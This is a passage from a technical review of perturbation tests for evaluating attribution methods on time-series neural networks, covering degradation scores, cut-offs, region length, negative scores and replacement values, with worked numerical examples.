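The gradient's loss of 0.45 equals the loss from random points in the last row. Without that comparison, it would look like strong support for the gradient. Across all four alterations, three networks and five methods, the attributions failed to beat the random choice in 19 of 60 comparisons. Only SHAP beat it every time, once by 0.46 to 0.45, and the published averages include no measure of spread. Schlegel and colleagues called the results preliminary and concluded that SHAP worked robustly for all the models, LIME suited none, and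 the other methods suited particular designs.

Using accuracy as the output adds a further problem. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) object in *TIMING* that accuracy depends on the true labels and so shifts attention from the model to the data. If a network misclassifies a recording because of a sensor glitch, a faithful attribution marks the glitch. Overwriting the glitch may correct the prediction, which raises accuracy and counts against the attribution. Recording the network's output for its own predicted class avoids this problem.

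The larger follow-up study exists only as a plan. In *An Empirical Study of Explainable AI Techniques on Deep Learning Models*, Schlegel, Keim and colleagues (2020) preregistered a comparison of 15 attribution methods on six kinds of network, with seven alterations and three tasks, for a total of at least 1,890 combinations. They planned to include forecasting, using the size of the forecast error instead of accuracy, and to check whether SHAP would come first again. They also planned stricter controls that would alter the same number of random points, ten per cent more, and ten per cent fewer. The preregistration reports no results, so it neither confirms nor weakens the 2019 findings.

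In a later experiment on three datasets, reported in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, Schlegel and Keim (2023) altered more and more points until the predicted class changed. For most datasets, at most 60 per cent of the series changed class, whichever of 16 replacements they used. A test that relies on a class change therefore gives little information about the series whose class stayed the same.

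### One curve or two

A random control shows whether a fall in output is unusual. Another way to find out is to run the test a second time in least-relevant-first order. Suppose a network assigns a series a probability of 1.00, and a researcher divides the series into eight segments and overwrites four of them. Two explanations, A and B, give these outputs:

| Segments overwritten | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
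|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first, A and B | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Least relevant first, A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Least relevant first, B | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The area over the most-relevant-first curve is 0.43 for both. But under B, overwriting the supposedly unimportant segments does almost exactly as much damage as overwriting the important ones.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are each a single reading from these curves. Comprehensiveness is the fall in output when the researcher removes the marked points, here 1.00 − 0.30 = 0.70 for both explanations. Sufficiency is the fall when the researcher keeps only the marked points and overwrites the rest, so a lower value is better. Keeping the four highest-ranked segments is the same as overwriting the four lowest, so sufficiency is 0.20 for A and 0.70 for B.

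The degradation score uses both curves in full. Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, defined it for images as the area between them. They took up an argument from 2017 that the most-relevant-first curve is not sufficient, because it favours whatever disrupts the network fastest. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, write the score for time series as

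$$DS = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(L_i - M_i\right),$$

where $m$ is the number of steps and $L_i$ and $M_i$ are the outputs after $i$ steps in least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first order. For A, the differences are 0.25, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.50, and the score is 0.41. For B, the only difference is 0.05 at the third step, and the score is 0.01. The scale runs from -1 to 1. Baer and colleagues take a positive score to suggest a correct attribution, zero an attribution that does not discriminate, and a negative score one that has the order backwards.

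A degradation score near zero can also occur when all segments matter equally. Suppose the network adds up eight equal contributions, one from each segment. The correct attribution gives every segment the same score, and the output falls along the same straight line regardless of the order in which the segments are perturbed. The degradation score measures how well an attribution separates important segments from unimportant ones, so it is 0 here even though the explanation is perfectly faithful.

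### The failure of the single curve on time series

Šimić, Sabol and Veas (2022), in *Perturbation Effect*, showed that the usual one-curve score misleads on time series. They tested eight attribution methods and a random one on ResNet and InceptionTime networks, with five datasets and eight replacements. They illustrated the failure with one series, one network and one explanation. With an unsuitable replacement, the probability dropped to 0 after one step in most-relevant-first order, which looks like an excellent result, but it also reached 0 after two steps in least-relevant-first order. The replacement had pushed the series so far from the training data that the order hardly mattered. Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025) present the same example in an extended study, *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*.

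An average over many series can also hide a method that works only on some of them, for instance on those of one class. The 2022 paper therefore introduced the Perturbation Effect Size, or PES, which counts series instead of averaging scores:

$$PES = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{n}$$

Here $n_+$ is the number of series for which the area under the most-relevant-first curve is the smaller, $n_-$ is the number for which it is the larger, and $n$ is the total. If that area is smaller for 80 series out of 100 and larger for 20, the PES is 0.60. Because a difference of 0.001 counts as much as one of 0.8, a replacement that barely alters the series can still produce a high PES. Šimić and colleagues therefore pair the PES with a measure of magnitude. Their Decaying Degradation Score weights each difference between the curves by the cube of the share of steps remaining, because they consider early differences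 the most informative about the ranking. Explanation A, whose gap widens late, drops from 0.41 to 0.31 after normalisation.

The 2025 study combines the decaying score and the PES in a Consistency-Magnitude Index, which is the harmonic mean of their absolute values, or zero if their signs conflict. Because it uses absolute values, the index can't distinguish a correct ranking of the points from a consistently reversed one. An attribution with a decaying score of -0.5 and a PES of -1 gets an index of 0.67, the same as one with scores of 0.5 and 1. Šimić and colleagues regard a consistent reversal as useful because it can be corrected, but someone has to notice it first, which isn't possible from the index alone.

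The extended study covered five architectures, 12 attribution methods and 23 replacements, with 27,600 perturbation runs for every series. Feature ablation, a form of occlusion, performed best overall. Grad-CAM did almost as well on the convolutional networks, where it applies, and Integrated Gradients came next. LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that treats the network as a black box, did poorly throughout, and random scores came last. KernelSHAP's poor performance seems to conflict with SHAP's robust performance in the 2019 study, although the two studies used different implementations, networks and scores.

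Šimić and colleagues also tried their index on an untrained ResNet, where no value exceeded 0.006, compared with 0.45 for the trained network. They reason that explanations of an untrained network must be noise. But an untrained network still computes a function of its input, which an attribution can describe faithfully. The values may be low because the network's output changes too little for any ranking to separate the curves.

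Researchers still use the one-curve version. *Signal or noise?* (2026) applied 12 attribution methods to 90 convolutional networks for electrocardiograms and overwrote up to 30 per cent of the input. The networks' AUROC, which measures how well they separate classes (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), fell to about 0.50 when SmoothGrad chose the points to overwrite. It fell only to 0.92 with Grad-CAM, the smallest drop for any method, although Šimić and colleagues had ranked Grad-CAM near the top using two curves. The two studies also used different data and networks, so comparing them cannot show why the results differ. One possible explanation is that Grad-CAM marks broad stretches while gradient methods scatter their highest scores, and overwriting scattered points may leave a more jagged signal. A second curve, made by overwriting the least relevant points first, would help show whether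 SmoothGrad had found the important points or had selected points in a pattern that is especially destructive regardless of their importance.

### Redundant and interacting points

Even two clean curves can lead to the wrong conclusion, because each step measures the effect of removing a segment after the earlier removals. Consider again a series of eight segments, of which the test overwrites up to four. The network's output is 0.9 if segments 3 and 6 are both intact and 0.1 otherwise, as it might be if a diagnosis required two events in the same recording. An explanation that ranks these two segments first gets a degradation score of 0.80. An explanation that ranks segment 3 first, then two irrelevant segments, then segment 6 gets the same score. This is a false pass, because overwriting segment 3 already lowers the output to 0.1, so the test can't detect that segment 6 is ranked too low.

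The
 output might instead stay at 0.9 as long as either segment is intact, much as in the earlier network with two equal spikes. The cumulative procedure handles this case better than a test that perturbs one point at a time, because the output collapses at the second step. The explanation that ranks both segments first gets 0.60, compared with 0.80 in the previous case, even though both explanations are exactly right. Scores can therefore differ between two networks without a difference in faithfulness.

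The cumulative procedure also fails when there are more copies of the evidence. In a recording of ten equally abnormal heartbeats, a network may need only one to reach its diagnosis. If the test overwrites five, both curves stay flat and every explanation scores 0, including the faithful one. Such redundancy is common in recordings of heartbeats and machine vibrations, which repeat the same pattern many times.

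### Explainers that work like the test

Feature ablation may have come first in the 2025 ranking because it is the most faithful method, or because it resembles the test. If an occlusion method and the test both replace segments with zeros, the method's top-ranked segment is by definition the one whose removal lowers the output most, and its bottom-ranked segment is the one whose removal lowers it least. No other explanation can then produce a wider gap between the curves at the first step. The cubic weights in the decaying score enlarge this advantage by giving the first step of a twenty-step test 18 per cent of the weight, compared with 5 per cent in the plain score.

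Because occlusion and the test use the same procedure, they can also make the same errors. If a run of zeros creates an abrupt edge that disrupts the classifier, occlusion gives the segment a high score, and the test confirms that score by writing the same zeros, although both have measured the effect of the edge. Samek and colleagues were aware of the general danger in 2015 and stressed that relevance propagation had no built-in advantage in their test, because it computes its scores by a conservation rule that doesn't involve overwriting pixels.

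Two facts weaken the charge that the 2025 result is circular. Šimić and colleagues used 23 replacements, so in most runs the explainer and the test probably did not insert the same values. Ablation also did not rank first on every architecture. Its average rank was 3.0 on a plain multilayer perceptron, behind DeepLIFT, compared with 1.1 to 1.3 on the four other architectures. However, all 23 versions of the test overwrite segments and record the output, so none could expose a fault in that approach.

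If a network's reliance on a time point is defined as its response when that point is overwritten, then occlusion computes the right quantity and there is no circularity. But a good score then confirms only that the explainer calculated this response correctly. We need other evidence to determine whether overwriting is a sound way to find out what a network relies on.

### Contributions that cancel

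Jang and colleagues argue that a test which removes many time points at once favors explanations whose top points all push the prediction in the same direction, because opposing effects cancel out. Suppose a patient's predicted risk is 0.60. One reading raises it by 0.30, another lowers it by 0.28, and several others raise it by 0.05 each. An explanation that ranks points by the size of their effect puts the first two on top, but removing both leaves the risk at 0.58, a change of only 0.02. Removing two of the minor readings changes it by 0.10, so an explanation that puts those on top scores better.

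Their remedy is to add up the changes at every step. The Cumulative Prediction Difference (CPD) is

$$CPD = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left\lVert F(x_k^{\uparrow}) - F(x_{k+1}^{\uparrow})\right\rVert_1,$$

where $F$ is the list of class probabilities, $x_k^{\uparrow}$ is the series without the $k$ points of highest absolute score, and the bars denote the sum of absolute changes over the classes. With two classes, the first explanation in the example gets 2 × (0.30 + 0.28) = 1.16 and the second gets 0.20. The companion measure, Cumulative Prediction Preservation (CPP), is the same sum when the researcher removes the points of lowest absolute score, and it should be small.

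Jang and colleagues tried this on intensive-care records with a recurrent network that predicts death in hospital. Extrmask and ContraLSP in the table are recent methods that learn which points to mask. TIMING is the group's own variant of Integrated Gradients that keeps random segments of the series unchanged along the path from the baseline.

| Ranking | Predictions kept after masking 10% (lower is better) | CPD over 50 points (higher is better) |
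|---|---|---|
| Extrmask | 0.930 | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 0.981 | 0.013 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 0.855 | 0.248 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 0.975 | 0.366 |

The two rows for Integrated Gradients come from the same attribution scores, ranked differently. Ranking them with their signs, so that supporting points come first, gives the best result in the first column. Ranking them by absolute value puts Integrated Gradients behind Extrmask in the first column but well ahead of it in the second. With 20 per cent of the points masked, ContraLSP came second of 14 methods on comprehensiveness, yet it had the lowest CPD of all over 50 points. Much of the apparent difference in quality in the older scores may therefore have come from how signs were treated. Signed ranking still suits some questions. If a doctor wants to know which points support a diagnosis,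 removing those points together is a reasonable test.

Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the cumulative measure also has a loophole, because alternating between positive and negative points can inflate it. Suppose a network uses the logistic function to convert a total of 0 into a probability, and four points contribute 2, 2, -2 and -2 to that total. Removing the two positive points first moves the probability from 0.50 to 0.12, 0.02, 0.12 and back to 0.50, a path of length 0.96. Alternately removing positive and negative points moves the probability back and forth between 0.50 and 0.12, a path of length 1.52. Both orders are legitimate because all four scores have the same absolute value. Jang and colleagues ask researchers not to use the signs to choose the order, but the formula does not prevent it.

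CPD also follows only the most-relevant-first curve, so a disruptive replacement can raise it for any explanation. CPP controls for this, but the main comparison across six real datasets reports only CPD. That comparison also has a milder form of the circularity problem, because Integrated Gradients and TIMING both measure contributions from a baseline of zero. On the intensive-care data, when zeros replaced the original values, TIMING scored 0.597, Integrated Gradients 0.549, and GradSHAP, a gradient-based approximation of SHAP, 0.522. With averages as replacements, TIMING and GradSHAP tied at 0.250 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.243. The match between baseline and replacement may explain part of TIMING's lead with zeros, but it cannot explain the results on a dataset of boiler faults, where TIMING was far ahead with either replacement.

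## How much to perturb and where to set the pass mark

Running a perturbation test requires choosing how many time points to overwrite and how high a score must be to count as good. Published work uses "threshold" for several of these choices, but they are separate settings, and some can change which of two explanations ranks higher.

### The settings and their usual values

Researchers use a cut-off to choose which time points count as important. *Introducing the Attribution Stability Indicator* (Schlegel and Keim, 2023) gives the 90th percentile as an example, which selects the 50 highest-scoring points in a series of 500. A percentile selects the same share of every series, regardless of how many points the network relies on. In that series, the researcher would overwrite at least 40 irrelevant points if the network relied on ten, and would leave at least 150 relevant points in place if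 it relied on 200.

A test that produces a curve also needs a step size and a stopping point. Šimić and colleagues do two runs, one from each end of the ranking, and stop each after overwriting half the series, so together the runs cover every point exactly once.

Region length is the number of neighbouring points the researcher overwrites together. Šimić and colleagues cut the series into segments and rank them by average score. Schlegel and Keim instead overwrite two extra points on each side of every selected point. This alters 54 points if the 50 selected points form one block, but up to 250, or half the series, if they lie at least five steps apart. At the same cut-off, an explanation with scattered scores can disrupt the series far more than one with compact scores.

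Researchers also need a rule for negative scores, which mark points that count against the predicted class. Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024), in *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*, build on the InterpretTime framework and rank only the positive scores. Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, compare InterpretTime, which ignores negative and zero scores, with AUC Difference, which ranks points by absolute value.

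| Work | How much the researchers overwrite | Regions or signs |
|---|---|---|
| Šimić and colleagues | Steps of 2.5% or 10%, up to 50% of the series | Segments ranked by average score |
| Papadeas and colleagues, InterpretTime | Quantiles 0.05, 0.15 and so on to 0.95, then 1.0 | Positive scores only |
| Papadeas and colleagues, AUC Difference | Steps of 4% of the series | Absolute values |
| Wei and colleagues | Quantiles from 5% to 95%, ten points apart | Positive scores only |
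| Schlegel and Keim | Everything above a percentile, such as the 90th | Two extra points on each side |
| *Signal or noise?* | Up to 30% of the input | |
| Jang and colleagues | The top 10% or 20% at once, or 50 points in turn | Absolute values in their own measure |

The same quantile of the positive scores can cover different numbers of points in different explanations. In a series of 100 points, one explanation may have 80 positive scores and another 20, so the top half of the positive scores is 40 points in the first and 10 in the second. InterpretTime's average measures allow for this by plotting the fall in output against the number of altered points. Wei and colleagues' newer measures, which compare individual series, plot results against the quantile itself, so they do not correct for this difference.

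### How a cut-off can reverse a ranking

An example model outputs $4a + 3b + 3c + 0d$. All four inputs are 1, so the output is 10. Removing an input means setting that input to 0. Explanation A ranks the inputs a, d, b, c, and explanation B ranks them b, c, d, a. The table shows how far the output falls.

| Inputs removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 4 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 6.25 |
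| Explanation B | 3 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 6.25 |
| Correct order: a, b, c, d | 4 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 7.75 |

Explanation A does better than explanation B when the researcher removes one or three inputs, but B does better when the researcher removes two. Averaged over all four cut-offs, they tie. The model and the explanations are the same throughout, so two laboratories using different cut-offs could both correctly report opposite results.

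In a model that adds up the contributions of its inputs, removing inputs from the largest contribution to the smallest gives the greatest possible fall in output at every cut-off. If the curves of two explanations cross, neither can be the correct ranking, and the cut-off only determines which error is penalised more. Explanation A ranks an irrelevant input second, while explanation B ranks the most important input last.

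This guarantee disappears when inputs interact. Suppose the output is $5\max(a, b) + 4c$, again with every input at 1. The best single input to remove is c, which lowers the output by 4. The best pair to remove is a and b, which lowers it by 5, while removing c with either a or b lowers it by only 4. No ranking is best for both one removal and two, so even an excellent explanation will score below another ranking on one of them.

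Adding the least-relevant-first curve does not establish whether A or B is better. The gap between A's two curves is 1 after one step, -2 after two, 1 after three and 0 at the end. B's gaps are the same with the signs reversed. The degradation score averages these gaps, so it is 0 for both over the full series. If the researcher stops at half the series, it is -0.5 for A and 0.5 for B, in units of the model's output. The Decaying Degradation Score of Šimić and colleagues weights the first of these two steps eight times as heavily as the second, which gives about 0.67 for A and -0.67 for B. B therefore ranks higher on the plain score but lower on the decaying score, even though the measurements and stopping point are the same.

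### Short and long regions

Šimić and colleagues ran all their experiments with regions of 2.5 per cent of the series and then with regions of 10 per cent. Short regions take more computing time because each pair of curves requires 40 altered copies of a series, compared with 10 for the long regions, and the researcher has to repeat this for every attribution method and replacement value.

The long regions usually gave lower scores. The highest Consistency-Magnitude Index that any attribution method achieved with each replacement fell on average by 0.04 for LSTMs and by 0.08 to 0.10 for the other four architectures. The drop varied more between datasets than between architectures. With the best replacement, it was about 0.32 on one set of engine recordings and 0.22 on another, but only 0.04 to 0.06 on the heartbeat and semiconductor-wafer data.

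Šimić and colleagues suspect that long regions take in too much irrelevant material. For example, suppose a series is divided into 40 segments and a network adds up equal contributions from ten of them, one in each tenth of the series. With regions of 2.5 per cent, the correct explanation ranks the ten important segments first for removal and gets a decaying score of 0.44. With regions of 10 per cent, every region contains one important segment and three unimportant ones, so all regions matter equally and the score falls to 0, even though the explanation is just as good. Engine recordings repeat the same pattern many times, which may be why their scores fell the most.

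Region length had much less influence on the order of the attribution methods. When Šimić and colleagues pooled the results for all datasets and architectures, feature ablation came first and Integrated Gradients second at both region lengths. On the convolutional networks, however, Grad-CAM overtook feature ablation when the regions were long. Its maps are blurry, so long regions suit them.

Part of this stability comes from how Šimić and colleagues combine results. They rank the attribution methods separately for each replacement and then average the ranks, weighting each ranking by the square of the highest index achieved with that replacement. In their illustration, feature ablation ranks first when noise is the replacement, with an index of 0.049, and Integrated Gradients ranks first when the series mean is the replacement, with an index of 0.451. The weights are 0.0024 and 0.203, so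 the noise ranking has little effect on the average ranks, which are about 1.01 for Integrated Gradients and 2.98 for feature ablation.

This protects the final ranking against a replacement that ruins every curve. But it gives the most weight to tests in which some explainer did very well. A replacement that happens to match the values an occlusion method writes into the series can raise both that method's index and the replacement's own weight in the average.

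### Explanations computed in chunks

Explanations can also be computed over regions. Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every subset of the features, which means 1,024 subsets for ten features and about 10^45 for the 150 points of a short recording. Researchers therefore often treat a chunk of consecutive points as one feature. Serramazza and colleagues did this in 2024, and Papadeas and colleagues cite that work as evidence that it cuts SHAP's running time by a few orders of magnitude.

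Papadeas and colleagues compared eight ways of dividing a series into chunks, using five datasets and four classifiers. The number of chunks mattered more than the method of placing the boundaries, and equal-length chunks usually did at least as well as those from algorithms that look for changes in the signal.

When SHAP is applied to chunks, it gives one score per chunk, but a perturbation test needs one per point. One option is to give every point the full score of its chunk. Papadeas and colleagues recommend dividing the score by the chunk's length, so that the points' scores add up to the chunk's score. The choice can reverse the ranking. If a chunk of 50 points has a score of 0.5 and a chunk of 5 points has a score of 0.3, the long chunk ranks first when every point gets the full score. Dividing gives its points 0.01 each and the short chunk's points 0.06 each, so the short chunk ranks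 first.

Dividing each chunk's Shapley value by the chunk's length improved the test results in most cases, especially on datasets with very uneven chunks. With equal chunks it made almost no difference. The Shapley values themselves stayed the same, so the improvement does not show that they became more faithful. A test that counts altered points gives better scores when the chunks with the largest fall in output per point come first, and dividing by length puts them in that order.

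### What happens to negative scores

Suppose a linear model's output is 5, with contributions of 4, 2, 2 and -3 from four time points, and an attribution reports them exactly. Removing the points in order of absolute value takes the output to 1, then up to 4, then to 2 and 0. If the test favors a rapid fall, the rise at the second step lowers the attribution's result. Ranking only the positive scores avoids the rise and takes the output to 1, -1 and -3, but the point with the negative contribution is never removed. An attribution that scored that point at -0.001 or -300 would do equally well, so a good result supports only the positive scores.

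AUC Difference, the measure that uses absolute values, is the area under an insertion curve minus the area under a deletion curve. For the deletion curve, the researcher replaces the highest-ranked points with values from the average series of an opposing class. For the insertion curve, the researcher starts from that average series and restores the original points in the same order.

Papadeas and colleagues found that AUC Difference and InterpretTime usually agreed but gave opposite results in a few cases. SHAP replaces points it treats as missing, and they tried both zeros and the average training series as replacements. For MiniRocket, a classifier that feeds the outputs of many convolutional filters to a linear model, the average scored better under AUC Difference on a dataset of hand movements, but zeros scored better under InterpretTime. For an explanation that used the average, accuracy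 under InterpretTime dipped slightly and then rose again as they altered more points, and the probability of the predicted class hardly changed, so the score was close to zero.

One possible cause is that perturbing the points with positive scores was not enough to change the prediction. But the two measures also write different values into the series. In addition, the researchers ran InterpretTime without the special training it was designed to be used with, because that training made some of their classifiers less accurate. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of the rule for negative scores, which would require changing only that rule.

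### What an average hides

A fixed cut-off can suit one series but not another. Wei and colleagues tested explanations of synthetic data from DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP that builds on DeepLIFT. When they overwrote the 15 per cent of points that DeepSHAP ranked highest, the model's output fell by an average of 66 per cent. But of four series they show, the output fell sharply for two and hardly fell for the other two. The selected points clustered on the burst of waves that determines the class in the first two series, but were scattered along the whole series in the others.

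An average of 0.66 could mean that every series loses about two-thirds of its output. It could also mean that 66 series in 100 lose everything and 34 lose nothing. Wei and colleagues distinguish such cases by the shape of the distribution, using its skewness and excess kurtosis:

$$\text{skew} = \frac{\kappa_3}{\kappa_2^{3/2}}, \qquad \text{kurt} = \frac{\kappa_4}{\kappa_2^{2}} - 3$$

Here $\kappa_i$ is the average of the $i$-th power of each series' distance from the mean. Skewness is strongly negative when most series show a large fall and a few show a smaller one. Kurtosis is high when most values lie close together. The researchers regard an attribution method as robust when it has both strongly negative skewness and high kurtosis. The split between 66 and 34 gives a skewness of only -0.68 and a kurtosis of -1.54, compared with -6.00 and 36.75 for their example of a robust method.

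On the synthetic data, DeepLIFT and a sampling version of Shapley values were close to DeepSHAP on the average measures but well behind it on these two. The researchers rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 across the six methods, so the gaps may be small in absolute terms.

Neither formula depends on where the distribution is centred, so subtracting 0.3 from every value leaves both results unchanged. KernelSHAP had a high kurtosis on noisy data because most of its values clustered near zero, meaning it failed consistently. Wei and colleagues therefore look at the shape only when the average is satisfactory.

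A small fall in the network's output for one series doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong. The network may give the class such a high probability that removing the most important points barely changes the output. When Wei and colleagues adjusted one network's training to calibrate its probabilities better, the attribution methods kept the same ranking. That is reassuring for comparisons between methods, but a doctor with a single electrocardiogram still can't tell whether a small fall comes from a poor explanation or from the network's high confidence. The fall may also be small because the cut-off is too low. If the decisive pattern fills 40 per cent of the recording, removing 15 per cent leaves most of the pattern in place, even when the explanation is perfect.

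### Penalising large changes to the series

Limiting how many points the researcher alters does not limit how much the series changes, since one enormous value can distort it more than fifty small edits. Schlegel and Keim address this with their Attribution Stability Indicator, which includes a penalty for the size of the change:

$$ASI = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[w_1 b + w_2(1 - d) + w_3 r_a + w_4(1 - r_x)\right]$$

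A lower score is better. The term $b$ is 0 if the predicted class changes and 1 if it does not, and $d$ measures how far the class probabilities move, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two terms use correlations rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, where $r_a$ compares the attributions before and after the perturbation and $r_x$ does the same for the series. A good explanation should therefore identify points where a small edit greatly changes both the prediction and the attribution.

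The penalty is a trade-off rather than a hard limit, and its strength depends on the weights. Schlegel and Keim mostly used weights of 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 3. With these, leaving the series unchanged scores 0.50, where lower is better. A perturbation that changes the class, moves the probabilities by 0.6 and leaves both the series and the attributions uncorrelated with the originals scores 0.54, so it does worse than no change. With all four weights set to 1, the same perturbation does better than no change, scoring 0.35 against 0.75.

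They chose the large fourth weight partly to find attributions that form separate clusters for each class when plotted in two dimensions. This worked less well on a dataset of household appliances, where weights of 0.5, 1, 1 and 2 gave scores that agreed better with the plots. Users may reasonably set weights to suit their own purposes, but if they choose weights because the results look right, the scores are not independent evidence that the explanations are faithful.

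Correlation can also miss changes to a series. Doubling every value, for example, leaves the correlation with the original at 1, so the indicator registers no change. Schlegel and Keim themselves propose adding a check for inputs unlike the training data.

### An explicit pass mark

Most of these scores allow researchers to rank explanations but don't specify when one is good enough. Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026), in *NVExplain*, set a pass mark for explanations of forecasts. They replace the $k$ highest-ranked past values with the average of the dataset and measure the change $\Delta_h$ in the forecast $\hat y_h$ for each future step $h$. The explanation passes at that step if

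$$\frac{\Delta_h}{|\hat y_h| + \epsilon} \ge \alpha \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta_h \ge \gamma\,\Delta_h^{\text{ctrl}}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The first condition requires a minimum effect. The second requires the effect to exceed that of a control by a factor $\gamma$ greater than 1. The control removes random and lowest-ranked values. Without the minimum effect, a change of 0.002 would pass if the control produced 0.001. Without the control, a replacement that disrupts every forecast would make every explanation pass.

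Li and colleagues applied the test to MOMENT, a forecasting model, using four datasets and 72 future steps. Their own method ranks past values by how much the model's internal representation changes as the input window moves forward. The table gives the percentage of steps that passed. The last column shows a second measure for the weather data, the difference between the effects of removing the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked values step by step.

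| Ranking | Industrial monitoring | Exchange rates | Illness | Weather | Top-bottom gap, weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.9 | 17.3 | 17.0 | 7.4 | 0.000 |
| Attention weights | 21.8 | 13.3 | 15.6 | 54.2 | -0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 83.8 | 83.8 | 76.1 | 48.5 | 0.048 |
| TimeSHAP | 99.1 | 67.6 | 44.4 | 64.8 | 0.060 |
| NVExplain | 99.1 | 88.9 | 67.1 | 96.3 | 0.145 |

The random row is the most useful for judging the test because it gives the false-pass rate for explanations that contain no information, which varies from 7 to 17 per cent between datasets. The weather columns show that the pass mark can also change a verdict. Attention weights passed more often than Integrated Gradients, even though removing the values that attention ranked lowest affected the forecast slightly more than removing those it ranked highest.

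The paper gives no values for $\alpha$, $\gamma$ or $k$, so a reader can't tell how demanding the test was or repeat it exactly. The natural way to justify the minimum effect is by its practical importance. A grid operator, for example, might care about any change large enough to require another power station. A relative effect doesn't always capture this importance, because it depends on where the scale has its zero. A change of one degree is 50 per cent of a forecast of 2 °C but less than 0.4 per cent of the same forecast in kelvins. With $\alpha$ at 5 per cent, the explanation would pass in degrees Celsius and fail in kelvins.

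The control margin could be based on the spread of the control results. If random rankings nearly always change the forecast by between 0.8 and 1.2, a factor of 1.5 is strict, but if they change it by between 0.2 and 3, an uninformative ranking will often pass by luck. Instead of using a fixed factor, researchers could compute the effects of many random rankings for each dataset and require an explanation to beat 95 per cent of them. About 5 per cent of random explanations would then pass, whatever the dataset. *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler version of this idea, a perturbation score measured relative to a random order. A score of zero means the explanation did no better than a random order, but the score alone does not establish how far above zero is enough.

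A fixed pass mark for the score would also put correct explanations of some networks at a disadvantage. The correct explanation of the network with ten equally important segments got a decaying score of only 0.44, while the correct explanation of a network that relies on one segment can get 1. Šimić and colleagues found a similar difference within one dataset of engine recordings. Their networks relied on fewer points to detect a fault than to recognise its absence, and explanations of the fault class scored higher. A pass mark between the two classes' scores would accept explanations of the fault class and reject those of the other, even if both were equally faithful.

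Random rankings are also easy to beat. On the weather data, NVExplain's attributions concentrate on the most recent values and shrink smoothly for older ones. A ranking that always put the latest values first, without using the model, might pass about as often, since forecasts tend to depend heavily on recent measurements. Li and colleagues did not include such a ranking among their baselines. Passing a test that this ranking fails would be much better evidence that an explanation describes this particular model.

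## What to put in place of the removed values

Deleting a time point would shorten the series and shift every later point, so a perturbation test replaces its value instead. The network processes the replacement as if it were a measurement. Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, point out that a stretch of a time series has no standard "off" state. A flat stretch in an electrocardiogram can mean the heart has paused, and a zero in a temperature record can mean it was freezing. The series in the UCR archive have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a zero there stands for an average reading. Average readings may still be more typical of one class than of another.

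### Six common replacements

The table applies six common replacements to the second point of the series (2, 1, 4, -3). Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the series, and $W$ is a window of $w$ points around $t$, in this case the first three points. Researchers differ in how they set the window and the noise.

| Replacement | New value | Result for the second point |
|---|---|---|
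| Zero | $x'_t = 0$ | 0 |
| Local mean | $x'_t = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{s \in W} x_s$ | 2.33 |
| Gaussian noise | $x'_t \sim N(\mu, \sigma^2)$ | Random, mostly between -1.5 and 3.5 |
| Uniform noise | $x'_t \sim U(\min x, \max x)$ | Random, between -3 and 4 |
| Sign flip | $x'_t = -x_t$ | -1 |
| Inversion | $x'_t = \max x - x_t$ | 3 |

Each of the four non-random rules leaves some values unchanged. Setting a point to zero or flipping its sign has no effect if the point is already 0, the local mean does not change a flat stretch, and inversion does not change a point at half the maximum. If a network relies on such a point, the test cannot detect that reliance. Noise almost always changes the value, but it also makes a smooth curve jagged, and the result varies from draw to draw.

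All six can produce an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the network's training data. Even an ordinary value can cause this, such as a reading of 12 °C between two readings of 25 °C taken a minute apart. The abrupt edges that inserted values create may affect some network designs more than others. One remedy is to retrain the network on altered series, so that its training data includes such inputs.

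A realistic replacement can still mislead. If a researcher replaces an abnormal heartbeat with a normal one, the series looks plausible, but it now contains evidence of health where it should contain no evidence either way.

### When one class has nothing to remove

Suppose a classifier sums the four values of a series, subtracts 2 and applies the logistic function to get the probability of class 1. For the series (0, 2, 2, 0), the sum is 4 and the probability is 0.88. An explanation that marks the two middle points is correct. Setting one of them to zero lowers the probability to 0.50, and setting both to zero lowers it to 0.12. Setting the outer points to zero leaves the probability at 0.88, so the degradation score over two steps is 0.57.

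The series (0, 0, 0, 0) belongs to class 0, again with a probability of 0.88. Setting any of its points to zero doesn't change it, so every explanation of this series gets a degradation score of 0, whether faithful or not.

Replacing removed values with 2 instead of 0 moves the problem to the other class. The all-zero series' probability of class 0 now falls to 0.50 after one replacement and 0.12 after two. The order still makes no difference because the classifier weights all four points equally, but with unequal weights the test could now separate good rankings from bad ones. For (0, 2, 2, 0), though, overwriting the two important points has no effect. Overwriting the outer points raises the probability of class 1, and the score of the correct explanation falls from 0.57 to 0.11.

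### Reversals on real data

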